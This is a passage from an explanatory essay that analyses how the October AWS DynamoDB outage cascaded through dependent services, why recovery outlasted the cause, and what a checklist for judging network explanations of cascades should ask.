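The graph explains most of the first failures after the record became empty. Services that used DynamoDB in the region failed almost together, with its failure as their common cause. Other failures spread in a chain. Software that manages AWS's physical servers could no longer record which servers it controlled, so AWS could not start new virtual servers on them. When AWS could start virtual servers again, a backlog delayed their network connections. Load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, then marked healthy servers as faulty because their connections were not ready.

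The graph also fits what kept working. Virtual servers that were already running did not need the missing record and stayed healthy. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. However, one dependency unexpectedly crossed regions. Redshift, a data analysis service, checked some users' identities through Northern Virginia, so those users could not run queries anywhere in the world.

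Timestamps alone would have been misleading. AWS dates the DynamoDB failure to 11:48 p.m., but lists Redshift errors from 11:47 and failures to start containers (packaged programs) from 11:45. AWS does not explain the difference. The services may have measured errors over different intervals, or some trouble may have started earlier. The documented dependencies are better evidence of how the failure spread than a gap of one to three minutes.

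The support website failed for a reason that the graph does not show. It moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass its account database if the database did not respond. But the database responded with invalid data, so the website blocked legitimate customers. The graph would show the same link between the website and the database whether the database sent invalid data or did not respond at all.

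### Why the outage outlasted its cause

AWS restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again by 2:40. The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., so about 80 percent of it came after the original failure had ended. In *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks from outside, also traces the start of the disruption to the conflict over the address record and puts the total at over 15 hours.

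Overload explains much of the delay. The server management software had to renew its control of a huge number of servers, and many attempts expired before it could complete them. It then queued new attempts, which expired too.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a queue can stop making progress. Suppose there are 6,000 requests, the software handles 100 a minute, and each request expires after ten minutes. The software completes the first 1,000 in time. The other 5,000 expire, and new attempts join the back of the queue. If the software still processes expired requests, it takes 50 minutes to reach the new ones, which have also expired by then. With the same dependencies and capacity, the software can finish all 6,000 in an hour if engineers clear the queue and admit only 1,000 requests at a time.

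The engineers' interventions were a series of partial removal tests.

| Time on 20 October | Action | What recovered | What still had problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Restored DynamoDB's addresses | DynamoDB | Starting new servers |
| 4:14 a.m. | Limited requests and restarted the server management software | Control of the servers, by 5:28 | Network connections of new servers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Stopped load balancers from automatically removing capacity | Connections through load balancers | Starting servers, until 1:50 p.m. |

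The first row shows that the missing addresses started the outage but no longer sustained it. The second is harder to interpret because the engineers had already tried other measures and then took two at about the same time. AWS's description of the queues makes the result plausible but does not show whether either measure would have been enough alone. The third row shows adaptation doing harm, since load balancers were removing capacity to protect customers from faulty servers, and connections recovered when engineers stopped the removals.

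### Why only one explanation is still disputed

AWS owned all the programs in the chain it described, knew their code and could see which program had called which. Its engineers could also repair one part at a time and watch the result. In the Flash Crash, thousands of independent traders affected one another through shared prices, and no investigator had all their programs. Several possible causes occurred within minutes of one another, and prices had recovered before anyone could test each cause separately.

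Explanations of the AWS outage agree partly because AWS holds the evidence. Outsiders can observe that DynamoDB's addresses disappeared, but not that one Enactor overwrote another's plan. AWS does not say why the first Enactor was so slow. It switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the conflict, and announced new tests of the recovery process. If AWS published a replay with and without the outdated check, outsiders could judge the explanation more directly.

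### A checklist for published explanations

A reader can ask the following questions about any network explanation of a cascade:

- **Links:** Could a failure really travel along each link, or does the link only show that two actors met or acted together?
- **Order:** Does each cause come before its effect by more than the possible clock error?
- **Survivors:** Does the explanation predict which actors kept working?
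- **Rivals:** Would a shared medium or a common cause fit the same records?
- **Removal:** Did anyone take away the supposed cause, and did the cascade stop?
- **Ordinary days:** Was the same cause present on other days without a cascade?
- **Network:** Would random links with the same degrees predict the outcome equally well?
- **Access:** Who holds the records, and can anyone else check them?
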